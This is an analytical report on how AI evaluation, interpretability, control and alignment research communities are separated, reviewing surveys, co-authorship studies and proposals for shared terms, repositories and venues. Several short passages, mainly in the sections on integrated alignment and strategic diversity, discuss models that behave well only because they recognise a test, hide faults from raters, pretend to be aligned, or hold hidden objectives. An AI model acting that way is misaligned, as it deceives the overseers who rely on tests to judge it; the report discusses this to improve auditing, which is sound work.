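Burden and colleagues surveyed more than 125 papers on AI evaluation and sorted them into six paradigms:

| Paradigm | What its researchers do | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems on standard tasks | 57% |
| Exploratory | Test hypotheses about how a system reasons | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | Infer underlying abilities, often with methods from psychology | 12% |
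| Evals | Look for unsafe behaviour, for example by red teaming | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Seek engineering guarantees, for example for self-driving cars | 7.9% |
| Real-world impact | Measure what happens when people use a system | 3.2% |

All six belong to verification as this report uses the word, so these divisions lie inside one of the four communities.

Burden and colleagues give an example of how terms can mislead. AI developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to mean tests of whether a system is safe to release, while a company thinking of buying the system uses the same phrase to mean tests of whether it can automate particular tasks. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act uses "evaluation" for both measuring capabilities and identifying risks, so officials could require the wrong kind of test.

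Burden and colleagues found that researchers relatively rarely mix paradigms, apart from combining benchmarks and evals. The counts for the six paradigms add up to 132, so only about six papers can have fallen under more than one. However, the team deliberately looked for papers that differed from one another, so the sample is a poor measure of how often researchers combine methods.

The survey also describes problems that may be no community's responsibility. Few researchers study the effects of AI systems in real use, and language models lack provable guarantees. Biecek and colleagues add that models increasingly work as parts of larger systems, such as agents that use other software, but testers rarely look for failures caused by interactions between the parts.

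It isn't clear that separation causes these gaps. Burden and colleagues attribute the small number of real-world studies to ethical constraints, practical difficulties and the slow pace of research with human participants. Guarantees require a deep understanding of how a system works, which researchers often lack for the most advanced models. Interpretability researchers might eventually provide that understanding, so this is a plausible case of one community needing another. But the main obstacle at present seems to be a lack of knowledge rather than too little contact between the communities.

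*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that alignment research has two structural problems. The *formalisation problem* is that researchers often report how a technique performed on specific models without giving a mathematical description that would let others generalise the result or compare it with another technique. The *coordination problem* is that the field has no clear scheme for describing where in an AI system each technique acts, or how techniques at different places affect one another.

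For the formalisation problem, Perrier recommends control theory, a branch of mathematics for keeping changing systems close to a desired state. (This is a different use of "control" from the community that steers trained models.) For the coordination problem, Perrier proposes a classification with ten levels, the Alignment Control Stack:

| Level | Example of an intervention |
|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Correcting memory errors |
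| 2. System software | Limiting the computing resources a program can use |
| 3. AI framework | Capping the size of training updates |
| 4. Model architecture | Removing less important weights |
| 5. Training process | Filtering the training data |
| 6. Behavioural output | Blocking harmful answers |
| 7. Interpretability and explanation | Altering an internal component |
| 8. Preference and reward | Training on human preferences |
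| 9. Multi-agent and social | Setting rules for communication between AI systems |
| 10. Societal impact | Passing laws |

The levels affect one another. For example, badly chosen training data at level 5 could defeat a good filter at level 6. Perrier illustrates the connection between these two levels with a toy model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the model's weights at step $t$, $u_t$ for the training update, and $y_t$ for a score of its behaviour, such as toxicity. The fixed vector $c$ links weights to behaviour, while $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise. An update $u_t$ changes the expected score by $-c^{\top}u_t$, so a researcher who studies behaviour could calculate how a training decision would affect it. In a real network, the relation between weights and behaviour is far from linear, and nobody knows an equivalent of $c$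 for most behaviours of interest. Perrier replies to such objections that even approximate models can provide insight and safety bounds.

The classification could be useful without the mathematics. If researchers stated the level at which their method acts, others could more easily look for conflicts. But the levels mix different kinds of things. Hardware is part of the system, training is a stage in the model's development, and explanation is a purpose. Training on human preferences is at level 8, although it changes the weights, as other training does at level 5. Researchers could easily put the same intervention at different levels, and Perrier doesn't test whether they would agree.

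### The proposal for integrated alignment

Reis and La Cava, who work on health informatics at Boston Children's Hospital, make the fullest case for combining methods. They divide alignment research into behavioural and representational approaches. Behavioural approaches, such as benchmarks, user studies and training on human preferences, use only a model's inputs and outputs. Representational approaches, such as sparse autoencoders and activation steering, examine or change the model's internal activity. Verification and much of refinement are therefore behavioural, while interpretability is representational.

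Behavioural and representational methods each have weaknesses that the other might cover. Behavioural tests measure what users care about and work on models whose weights are secret. But a model may behave well on the tested inputs and badly elsewhere, or behave well only because it recognises the test. Looking inside the model with representational methods might reveal this, but these methods become much harder to apply as models grow, and they mostly detect concepts researchers already know.

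Reis and La Cava give the example of language models trained on web data containing medical misinformation. These models could score as well on commonly used medical benchmarks as models trained on clean data. This shows that a single kind of test can miss a serious fault. It is weaker evidence for crossing the behavioural–representational divide, because the same study proposed checking the models' statements against a database of biomedical relations, which is another behavioural test.

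Reis and La Cava look to immunology and cybersecurity for ways to combine defences. The immune system uses many types of cell and antibody, and helper T cells coordinate them. It also adapts to new infections and eliminates cells that react too strongly to the body. Security engineers use overlapping defences, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and share records of known threats, such as the MITRE ATT&CK database. They also plan for recovery because they expect attackers to get through any defence eventually.

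The paper derives twelve design principles from these comparisons. Developers should use several alignment methods together, apply them at scales from single neurons to behaviour, monitor many layers of the model, and interpret each method's results in light of the others. They should also look for anomalies, do red teaming, keep testing after release, and adapt their methods to new kinds of misalignment. The other four principles are to suppress detectors that raise too many false alarms, plan for failure and repair, share tools and known faults openly, and maintain "strategic diversity" between alignment and checking.

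The analogies are a reasonable source of ideas, but they don't show that the twelve principles would work together. Natural selection has tested immune systems against infections for millions of years, while the combined principles have had no similar test on AI models.

Reis and La Cava admit that using several methods has three drawbacks: it takes more computation, it produces more false positives, and someone has to coordinate the methods and interpret their results. The false positives could be a big problem. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 5% of sound models, the chance that at least one flags a given sound model is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Developers could require several detectors to agree, but then they would miss faults that only one can detect, and catching those faults was the reason for using different detectors. To decide which alarm to believe, developers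 need people who understand how more than one kind of detector goes wrong.

### Why strategic diversity needs contact

Strategic diversity is the rule that the methods used to check a model should differ from those used to align it. Reis and La Cava illustrate it with a room full of insects. A cleaner turns on the ceiling light, most of the insects run under the sofas, and the cleaner removes the rest. A health inspector who relies on the same light then finds nothing. Similarly, if developers train a model until human raters like its answers, approval from similar raters is poor evidence that the model is safe, because training may have taught it to hide a fault from raters instead of removing the fault.

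Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the differences between methods could matter. Suppose one safety technique fails with probability 1%, and ten others each fail with probability 10%. If the ten failed independently, they would all fail with probability $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, so together they would be far safer than the single technique. But if they always failed together, that probability would stay at 10%, ten times the single technique's.

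Dung and Mai then judged seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned from early in training. They concluded that training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of the conditions, and that training on AI feedback is vulnerable to the same five and a sixth. Using both would therefore add little protection. They found only two weaknesses in representation engineering, which changes behaviour through a model's internal representations. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, shares only one of them.

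These are Dung and Mai's exploratory judgements, not measured failure rates. Their analysis also excludes safety evaluations, so it doesn't show how often a training method and the check on it would fail together, which is the question strategic diversity raises.

Separate communities may preserve a variety of methods, but separation doesn't guarantee variety, as the overlap between the three attribution literatures suggests. To choose a check that differs from the training method, an auditor has to know what that method was. If developers had trained a model against a detector of its internal signs of deception, an auditor who unknowingly used a similar detector would be repeating much the same test the model had been trained to pass. The auditor needs to know what refinement researchers did, but doesn't need to adopt their standards or publish in their venues.

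Contact also creates a risk that developers who learn about a good check may start training against it. One study that Reis and La Cava praise monitored both behaviour and internal representations while training a model, and substantially reduced deceptive behaviour. By their rule, an auditor of that model should then look for a third method. Deep integration and strategic diversity are therefore in tension. The best arrangement is probably for developers to tell auditors everything about training, while auditors keep some of their tests secret.

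### Whether separation causes the harm

Most of these authors assert that separation does harm but don't measure how much. Reis and La Cava support their account of the divide partly by quoting Zhang and colleagues, Burden and colleagues, and Bereska and Gavves, so the agreement between these papers is less independent than it looks. The quoted complaints are also about other boundaries. Burden and colleagues describe divisions within behavioural testing, while Bereska and Gavves describe a difference in terminology between mechanistic interpretability and mainstream AI research. Roytburg and Miller did measure separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, but a count of who works with whom can't show how much harm the separation does.

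Some of the divide also comes from a lack of access to models, which better relations between researchers wouldn't fix. Reis and La Cava point out that many developers of leading models keep the weights secret, so outside researchers can only test behaviour. Even an auditor who knows the interpretability research well can't use it on those models. Reis and La Cava therefore ask developers to release weights or give approved researchers controlled access.

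Combining methods in one system also doesn't require merging the fields that produced them. A developer can hire specialists from both fields. In one of Reis and La Cava's own examples, an audit team used both kinds of method to uncover a model's hidden objectives.

Critics of separation can reasonably reply that its harm is hard to measure, since nobody can count the discoveries that researchers failed to make, and people who miss a relevant paper usually don't know they missed it. Defenders of separation haven't measured its benefits either. Successfully combining work from different communities also depends on people who know more than one literature, or at least know whom to ask, and such people will be scarce if the communities rarely meet. We can't infer from a few successful teams how many others never thought of combining the work.

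The critics can also reply that they mostly don't want a merger. Perrier wants to keep existing approaches and add a formal framework to them. Reis and La Cava call for "an integrated field", but they ask for shared conferences and journals, common computing resources, and open databases of faults. They doubt that everyone will agree on one set of terms, and suggest tutorials that translate one subfield's language for members of another.

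## The case for shared vocabulary and venues with distinct methods

Many critics of separation hold a middle position. They accept that explaining, testing, steering and retraining a model take different methods, but they ask for common terms, common standards for reporting results, and places to meet. Biecek and colleagues cite the Society for Neuroscience as their precedent for connecting groups that study the same thing. It gave neuroanatomists, neurophysiologists and neuropsychologists a common forum without abolishing their fields.

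Researchers can often share terms and standards without sharing methods, as the middle position assumes. An auditor who runs benchmarks and an interpretability researcher who deletes components can use the same name for a model version and list their test inputs in the same format. But a standard for reporting evidence can turn into a rule about which evidence counts, which favours some methods over others. The case for the middle position is therefore stronger for shared terms and records than for shared standards of proof.

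### Words that change meaning between groups

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, complain that researchers use several central terms without consistent definitions. "Alignment" can mean fit with one user's wishes or with the values of society, and "control" can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a particular set of guardrails. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "independent verification" for something different again, an attempt by another team to repeat or break a result. The same problem affects other common words:

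| Word | Meanings in use | A likely misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Testing whether a model works reliably; proving mathematically that it has a stated property; having another team check a result | Taking a passed test for a guarantee |
| Control | Steering a trained model; keeping a changing system close to a desired state (control theory); safeguarding against a model that may be misaligned | Taking a way to change a model's tone for a defence against a hostile model |
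| Interpretability | A model simple enough for people to follow; an explanation that researchers add afterwards to a complicated one | Taking a plausible explanation for the model's actual computation |
| Alignment | Fit with a user's wishes; fit with the values of society | Taking an obedient model for a harmless one |
| Robustness | Working on unfamiliar data; resisting inputs that an attacker designed; of a finding, surviving attempts to break it | Taking good results at a second hospital for resistance to attack |

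"Mechanistic" has several meanings too, and Jha and colleagues' three ideals divide "alignment" in yet another way.

To see how a mix-up could matter, suppose a company sells hospitals a "verified" model for reading chest X-rays. Its testers swapped the side markers on 3,000 images, and the diagnosis never changed. If the true failure rate on such images is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave reasonably open:

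$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 tests, this is about 0.1%. A hospital group that runs the model on a million such images could still get a thousand changed diagnoses, and even this figure assumes its images resemble the test images.

A buyer who knows formal verification might take "verified" to mean that somebody had proved the model safe from this fault. A typical proof would concern an image $x$ and every image $x'$ that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in any pixel:

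$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the model's diagnosis. The proof covers every small change, including ones nobody would think to test. But swapping a marker changes some pixels a lot, so the proof wouldn't cover it. The statement could also be true of a model whose original diagnosis was wrong.

Neither kind of evidence is simply better. The company could avoid the confusion by writing "no changed diagnoses in 3,000 marker swaps", and its testers wouldn't have to learn to write proofs. The hospital would then know what nobody had checked, though the model would be no safer.

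### How groups cooperate without agreeing

Historians and sociologists of science have studied how people with different standards work together, and their findings mostly favour the middle position. Galison's *Trading with the Enemy* starts with physics, where theorists, experimenters and instrument makers had their own ways of deciding what was real, and experimenters had many of their own journals and conferences. If Kuhn was right that separate lexicons hinder communication, these groups should have had great trouble cooperating, yet they routinely built things together.

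Galison, a historian of physics, explains this with the idea of a *trading zone*, where groups trade things without agreeing on what they mean. Two people can swap a salt shaker for a statuette even if one thinks the statuette is sacred and the other just likes how it looks. Groups that keep trading develop a simplified shared language. It may begin as a few terms and, in rare cases, become rich enough to train students in from the start, as happened with biochemistry.

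Galison's best-known case is radar. During the Second World War, physicists needed radio engineers to design the apparatus, and the engineers needed physicists to make the circuits effective. The engineers analysed a complicated component by replacing it with an "equivalent circuit", a simpler one with the same relation between input and output. The physicist Julian Schwinger learned this approach and after the war applied it to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, by ignoring details of a collision that did not affect its final state. The exchange changed how the physicists did theory, even though they had far more prestige than the engineers.

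In model research, a direction in a model's internal activity could play a similar role. An interpretability researcher who finds one can give it to a control researcher, along with which layer to add it to and how much to add. The control researcher doesn't have to believe that the direction represents one of the model's concepts. The two only need to agree on how to add it and how to measure the effect, and a verification researcher can do the measuring.

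A trading zone can also start from a disagreement. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists were counting curves of a certain type on a surface, each group using methods the other found incomprehensible. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed. The AI communities could look for similar disagreements. For example, an auditor and an interpretability researcher could each predict which of a hospital's X-rays a model will misread. They would need almost no shared vocabulary, only the same list of images, and if their predictions differed, at least one of them would have something to learn.

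Galison doesn't suggest that such exchanges always last. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists had high hopes for a joint field called neutronics, but it more or less disappeared. The radar groups were also pushed together by a war. It isn't obvious what would do the same for the four AI communities, though the mathematicians and string theorists needed only their own curiosity and ambition.

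Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a less equal group, the people who built up the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about evolution and the environment. Annie Alexander, the heir who funded the museum, wanted to record California's vanishing wildlife. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and cared about conservation, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige. They cooperated without settling these differences.

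Star and Griesemer attribute this partly to *boundary objects*, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. They describe four types, and each has a plausible counterpart in model research:

| Type of boundary object | At the museum | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Repository: an indexed store from which each group takes what it needs | The specimen collection | A catalogue of findings about models |
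| Ideal type: a simplified description that fits no single case exactly | The idea of a species | A textbook diagram of a language model |
| Coincident boundaries: one outline with different contents | Maps of California, with campsites for collectors and "life zones" for biologists | One model version, with a list of failures for auditors and a map of components for interpretability researchers |
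| Standardised form | The form that collectors filled in for each animal | A form for the model version, inputs, settings and result |

But the museum is a weak example for keeping the communities' methods entirely distinct, because Star and Griesemer give equal credit to standardised methods of collecting. Grinnell issued precise instructions for preserving and labelling animals and for noting where and when collectors caught them. The museum had reason to be precise. In one letter, Alexander reported two broken skulls and complained that it was almost impossible to stop trappers from hitting animals on the head. The instructions explained how to collect but not why, so amateurs could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory.

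The AI communities would probably need common methods of recording their findings. A report that a model relies on texture is of little use to anyone else if the researcher doesn't record the model version and which images showed the fault. The communities could share these methods and still analyze models differently, but researchers who prefer to keep notes their own way would lose some independence.

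The museum's cooperation also depended on authority. Alexander hired and fired the staff and chose where expeditions went. The four AI communities have no such patron, although a large funder could come close. Star and Griesemer nevertheless think that protocols which merely impose one group's vision on the rest are sure to fail, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one successful museum.

Some cooperation depends on particular people rather than objects. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term *interactional expertise* for the ability to talk with specialists in their own terms without being able to do their work. As Galison describes it, Collins's test is whether an outsider could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist in conversation if nobody asked for mathematics or handed over any equipment. Galison finds the argument persuasive and compares this skill to the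 simplified language of a trading zone.

In model research, a person with this skill might be an auditor who can't train a sparse autoencoder but knows to ask whether deleting a feature damaged the whole model. Such people would make valuable reviewers, especially for a journal that recruits from neighbouring fields, as the Alignment Journal plans to do. Developing this skill is also the best argument for shared venues, as opposed to shared vocabulary. A glossary can define a feature, but people mostly learn which objections specialists take seriously by spending time with them, so a joint conference would do little to help if each community attended only its own sessions.

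### What the proposals would set up

Biecek and colleagues want two kinds of catalogue. One would list datasets, because a serious analysis of one model can involve dozens of them and thousands of test cases, and other researchers can hardly reproduce the work if these are lost. The other would record how models descend from one another. Hugging Face, a website that hosts over a million models, mostly lists them as isolated items. With a machine-readable family tree, a researcher who found a bias in one model could see which descendants might have inherited it. They would still need testing, since further training may have removed the bias or made it worse.

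The repository of findings that Biecek and colleagues propose would work somewhat like Wikipedia. Each entry would describe one finding about one model version, including the kind of behaviour, and link to the materials needed to reproduce it. A non-profit consortium would check entries and handle the disclosure of dangerous flaws. They want it to be independent of any single company and to have long-term funding, because a catalogue quickly loses value when nobody maintains it. They admit that it may be too early to design the platform in detail.

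The COVID-19 X-ray models show how an entry could help several communities at once. DeGrave and colleagues could have recorded that swapping the side markers changed the prediction, and attached the edited images. Other researchers could then have used the entry without adopting saliency maps. An auditor could have run the same images through other models, a control researcher would have had the artefact that someone must identify before using P-ClArC, and a refinement researcher would have known which training images to look for.

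Biecek and colleagues propose a conference category for model analyses, in which reviewers would judge papers by the rigour of the analysis, the reliability of the evidence and how well the findings transfer. The last criterion is questionable, because a serious fault in a model that millions of people use is worth publishing even if no other model has it. They themselves praise neuroscience for learning from single patients, whose cases suggested ideas that other researchers then tested on groups.

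The translational tutorials that Reis and La Cava suggest have a good precedent in physics. In the 1960s, James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook on quantum field theory. According to Galison, the first volume gave experimenters rules for drawing the diagrams for a process, turning them into a mathematical expression, and solving it. The second gave theorists the proofs and the difficult cases. Some calculations in the first volume were more elaborate than those in the second, so it wasn't just a simplified version. A tutorial for auditors on sparse autoencoders could likewise explain how to check whether a feature affects the output, and when to distrust the feature, without explaining how to train the autoencoder.

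Gekker and colleagues propose a standard taxonomy of AI security terms, including a "living glossary" that would list multiple definitions for words used in more than one way. They also suggest workshops between research communities, surveys of how people use the terms, and tests of whether new definitions improve understanding. The tests may be the most valuable part, because they could show that the glossary isn't working.

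The proposal comes with a ranking. Researchers from the security company Irregular and the think tank RAND invited 14 people to a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. These participants rated the importance of candidate projects from 1 to 5, and the organisers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the organisers counted the existing efforts. They then calculated

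$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

The taxonomy is ninth on the published list of the most cost-effective projects. Its raw score was tenth out of 68, but the organisers left out a higher-scoring project that was also on their list of the most important ones. The taxonomy did not make the top ten for importance, with an average score of 15.2, compared with 46.9 for the leading project, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems.

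Even the 15.2 average depends heavily on one or two raters. It could not have exceeded 10 unless at least one rater gave the taxonomy the top mark, and with at most 14 raters, each top mark added at least 7 points. All the participants were experts in cybersecurity and AI, in AI policy and national security, or in both. The ranking is therefore reasonable evidence that some security experts consider clearer terms an inexpensive and moderately useful project, but it is not much evidence about what interpretability or refinement researchers need.

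Navaie goes further than vocabulary and proposes a code of eight principles for evidence in safety and alignment research, covering areas such as openness, reporting of negative results, independent verification, red teaming and explicit accounts of uncertainty. The demands increase with the stakes. Researchers doing exploratory work would mainly label their conjectures and keep a simple record of what they don't know, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model would have to satisfy all eight.

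Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations properly. All four papers on red teaming or robustness reported worst-case tests, but none of the six on mechanistic interpretability or training from human feedback did. This good practice seems to have stayed within one community. However, Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers that cite independent checks could be as high as 28%.

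A separate audit of eight influential papers is harder to interpret. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every research area, but the results show averages of 0.75 to 1 out of 2 in three of the four areas. The single interpretability paper scored zero for red teaming, which seems unfair because it explains a mechanism and makes no claim about attackers. The sliding scale of demands mostly solves this problem by requiring a red-team report only for claims about reducing severe risks or justifying a release.

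### Weak incentives, premature terms and unequal power

A sceptic could say these measures are too weak to change anything. Researchers can already define their terms and attend each other's talks, but mostly don't, because their careers don't depend on it. Navaie concedes much of this about the proposed code. A company that pays for hostile replications of its own safety claims bears the cost alone while its competitors move faster.

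Navaie proposes changing the incentives. Conferences could make evidence standards a condition of acceptance, funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and regulators could write the standards into codes of practice and purchasing rules. This would probably work better than appealing to good will, but it would also bring the middle position closer to the forced integration that defenders of separation fear. The distinction is still worth keeping, because requiring researchers to name the exact model version leaves them free to choose their methods, while requiring them all to report a benchmark score would limit that choice.

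The museum example suggests a gentler answer. Grinnell and Alexander paid their trappers, so the trappers didn't need to care about ecology. A submission category for model analyses would similarly offer researchers something they already want, a publication. Contributing to a glossary would benefit them much less, so the glossary is probably the proposal most likely to stall. The record of existing venues and standards will be better evidence on this than the theory.

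A second worry is that fixed terms could preserve immature ideas. If everyone had to file findings under "feature" or "circuit" today, researchers might keep looking for features and circuits long after a better idea was available. Gekker and colleagues warn that premature standardisation can suppress valuable diversity. They want a glossary to record disagreements that come from different assumptions and to settle only those that come from unclear wording.

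Grinnell standardised the notes and left the theory open, and a repository could do the same. It could require contributors to record that adding a certain direction at a certain layer changed a certain score, but let them leave the direction unnamed. Later researchers could then reclassify the finding without repeating the experiment. This approach has limits, because Biecek and colleagues want categories such as "shortcut" and "bias", which already contain a judgement. Simple tags that anyone can revise may be enough at first. Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend putting ease of finding things ahead of a formal taxonomy in a hub of security resources, the project they rank as most cost-effective.

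Keeping terms consistent is hard even within one paper. The eighth principle in Navaie's code is "epistemic hygiene" in the list of obligations, where it concerns bias and the labelling of speculation, but "decision relevance" in the scoring rubric, where it concerns what decision-makers may conclude. A community adopting the code now would have to choose which version to use.

The hardest objection to answer is that somebody has to choose the shared terms, and it will probably be whoever has the most power. Galison reports a suggestion from linguists that when unequal groups create a common language, the stronger group often supplies the words and the weaker one the grammar. He suspects something similar happened with radar, where the terms came from physicists and the ways of calculating from engineers. In AI, the words would then tend to come from the large companies that build the models.

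A glossary can list several definitions without choosing among them, and independent governance would reduce the influence of any one company. But a law or a database field usually needs a single definition, so neither measure helps much there. In radar research, physicists supplied the words, but the engineers' way of calculating influenced physics for years, which suggests that weaker groups can have influence without setting the vocabulary. For a small community such as mechanistic interpretability, getting others to test explanations by intervention may matter more than getting them to adopt its terms.

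## How separate the communities are

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how separate the four communities are, though their separation has mostly been assumed so far. Existing studies instead measure how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, how often each field discusses the other, which topics AI safety covers, and who cites interpretability research on language models. The boundary between safety and ethics cuts across the four communities.

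### Who writes papers with whom

The best-known figure comes from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search and a language model check to narrow these to 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. From these they built a network linking people who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors.

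*Homophily* is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller report a homophily of 83.1%, which they describe as more than four in five collaborations taking place between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha and colleagues mistakenly cite this result as evidence of "citation homophily". Roytburg and Miller deliberately studied co-authorship instead of citations, and people who never write together may still read each other's work closely.

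The 83.1% is also less solid than it looks because of how the study labels people. A paper that matches only safety keywords counts as pure safety, one that matches only ethics keywords counts as pure ethics, and one that matches both counts as mixed. The study labels each author the same way, based on all of their papers. Of the 4,564 authors, 27% are pure safety, 22% are pure ethics and 51% are mixed, meaning they have worked on both sides or at least used both vocabularies.

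The headline figure can't describe the pure authors alone. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never be co-authors in this collection. Among pure authors, homophily would be 100%. The published percentages suggest that the calculation sorted everyone, including the mixed authors, into two camps. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations stay within safety and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within ethics. For every 100 links between the camps, those figures imply about 277 links inside safety and 214 inside ethics, and

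$$\frac{277 + 214}{277 + 214 + 100} = 83.1\%$$

The sum only works if there are two groups and no third. So "exclusively" is wrong, and the figure probably counts people as safety researchers even if they use only slightly more safety keywords than ethics keywords.

The two camps are still somewhat separate. Links between them are about a third as common as chance would predict. If the same number of links had formed at random, about 51% would have stayed within a camp.

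Part of even this gap is built into the method, though, because the labels come from the same papers that create the links. Someone with two papers gets part of their label from each, so writing one paper together already pulls two people towards the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random. Shuffling removes the built-in connection, so this test can't show how much of the 83.1% that connection explains. A cleaner design would label each author using only the papers written without the co-author in question.

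The study's other headline claim is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. However, the detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels the figure was still 86.4%, because prolific authors lie on most of the short paths between any two groups in a network like this, including groups picked at random. The concentration therefore mostly reflects co-authorship patterns and is little evidence that the two fields depend on a few go-betweens.

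The distances between researchers are also modest evidence of a divide. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

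None of this could reveal a gap between the four communities, because the safety keywords include "mechanistic interpretability", "red teaming", "formal verification" and "human feedback". An interpretability researcher and a red-teamer would belong to the same group even if they had never heard of each other. "Algorithmic audit" is an ethics keyword, which splits the verification community between safety and ethics.

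### Silence counted as disengagement

Co-authorship is a demanding test, since people can discuss each other's work without collaborating. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for such discussion in 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers were all those published at FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society since both began in 2018. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

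A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, meaning how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The other was for integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
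| Compartmentalised coexistence: both fields' concerns appear side by side | Low | High | 72 |
| Radical confrontation: the paper rejects the other field's approach | High | Low | 32 |
| Critical bridging: the paper sets out disagreements and looks for joint work | High | High | 59 |

Therefore, 95.4% of the scored papers count as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage" with the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't measure refusal. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score whatever the reason, and 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention it. A paper on training sparse autoencoders faster, for example, would count as disengaged from AI ethics even though its topic gives little reason to discuss ethics. Another 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers mention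 the other field but still count as disengaged, usually because the mention is superficial. The 95.4% figure shows a lack of engagement, but it isn't evidence that most of these researchers considered engaging and decided against it.

The categories are also hard to apply. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model's scores using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with, and changed their own scores when persuaded. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but part of that rise came from moving their scores toward the model's, so the earlier figures are a better guide to how clear the categories are.

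The 272 papers included all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of those it had classified as disengaged. Even if all 100 classifications had been correct, the true error rate among disengaged papers could be about 3%. That would mean around 100 misclassified papers, while the three rare modes contain 163 papers combined. Correcting these errors would hardly change the share of disengaged papers, but the number that bridge the fields could be much higher than 59.

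The engaged papers are mostly about which values AI systems should serve and who should govern them, which may matter more here than how many such papers there are. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness against attacks, a topic that 20% of the disengaged papers address. The fields engage with each other much less on the technical questions that the four communities study. Yet both literatures use saliency maps and autoencoders, so a lack of discussion evidently doesn't mean that no tools pass between them.

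Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging problems, bridging communities and bridging worldviews. Bridging problems means finding questions that both sides need answered. Bridging communities means building social and institutional links, and bridging worldviews means addressing the moral and political values behind each side's priorities. They argue only for bridging problems. They warn that bridging communities or worldviews may be neither feasible nor desirable, because separate communities can pursue parallel lines of inquiry that "a forced synthesis" would dilute. They leave the question of communities to sociologists and anthropologists.

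The distinction is also useful for the four communities. One problem that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify as shared is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. According to an ethics paper in their collection, many benchmarks don't clearly define what they are supposed to measure. A safety paper makes a similar point about probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity. A probe for truthfulness may instead be detecting, for example, whether a sentence contains a negation. An auditor and an interpretability researcher could work on this problem together without a joint conference.

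### The changing mix of topics

An older study comes closer to covering the four communities, although it describes the field before chatbots became popular. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The map groups papers into clusters by the citations between them. Toner and Acharya looked for clusters on robustness (finding and preventing failures in systems that generally seem to work well), interpretability, and reward learning (getting a system to learn what people want instead of specifying it directly).

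One citation study found eight research clusters containing 15,197 papers in total. Three clusters were on robustness, two on interpretability and three on reward learning, areas that correspond loosely to verification, interpretability and refinement. Each cluster fell mainly within one area, which is some evidence that citations already followed these lines by 2021.

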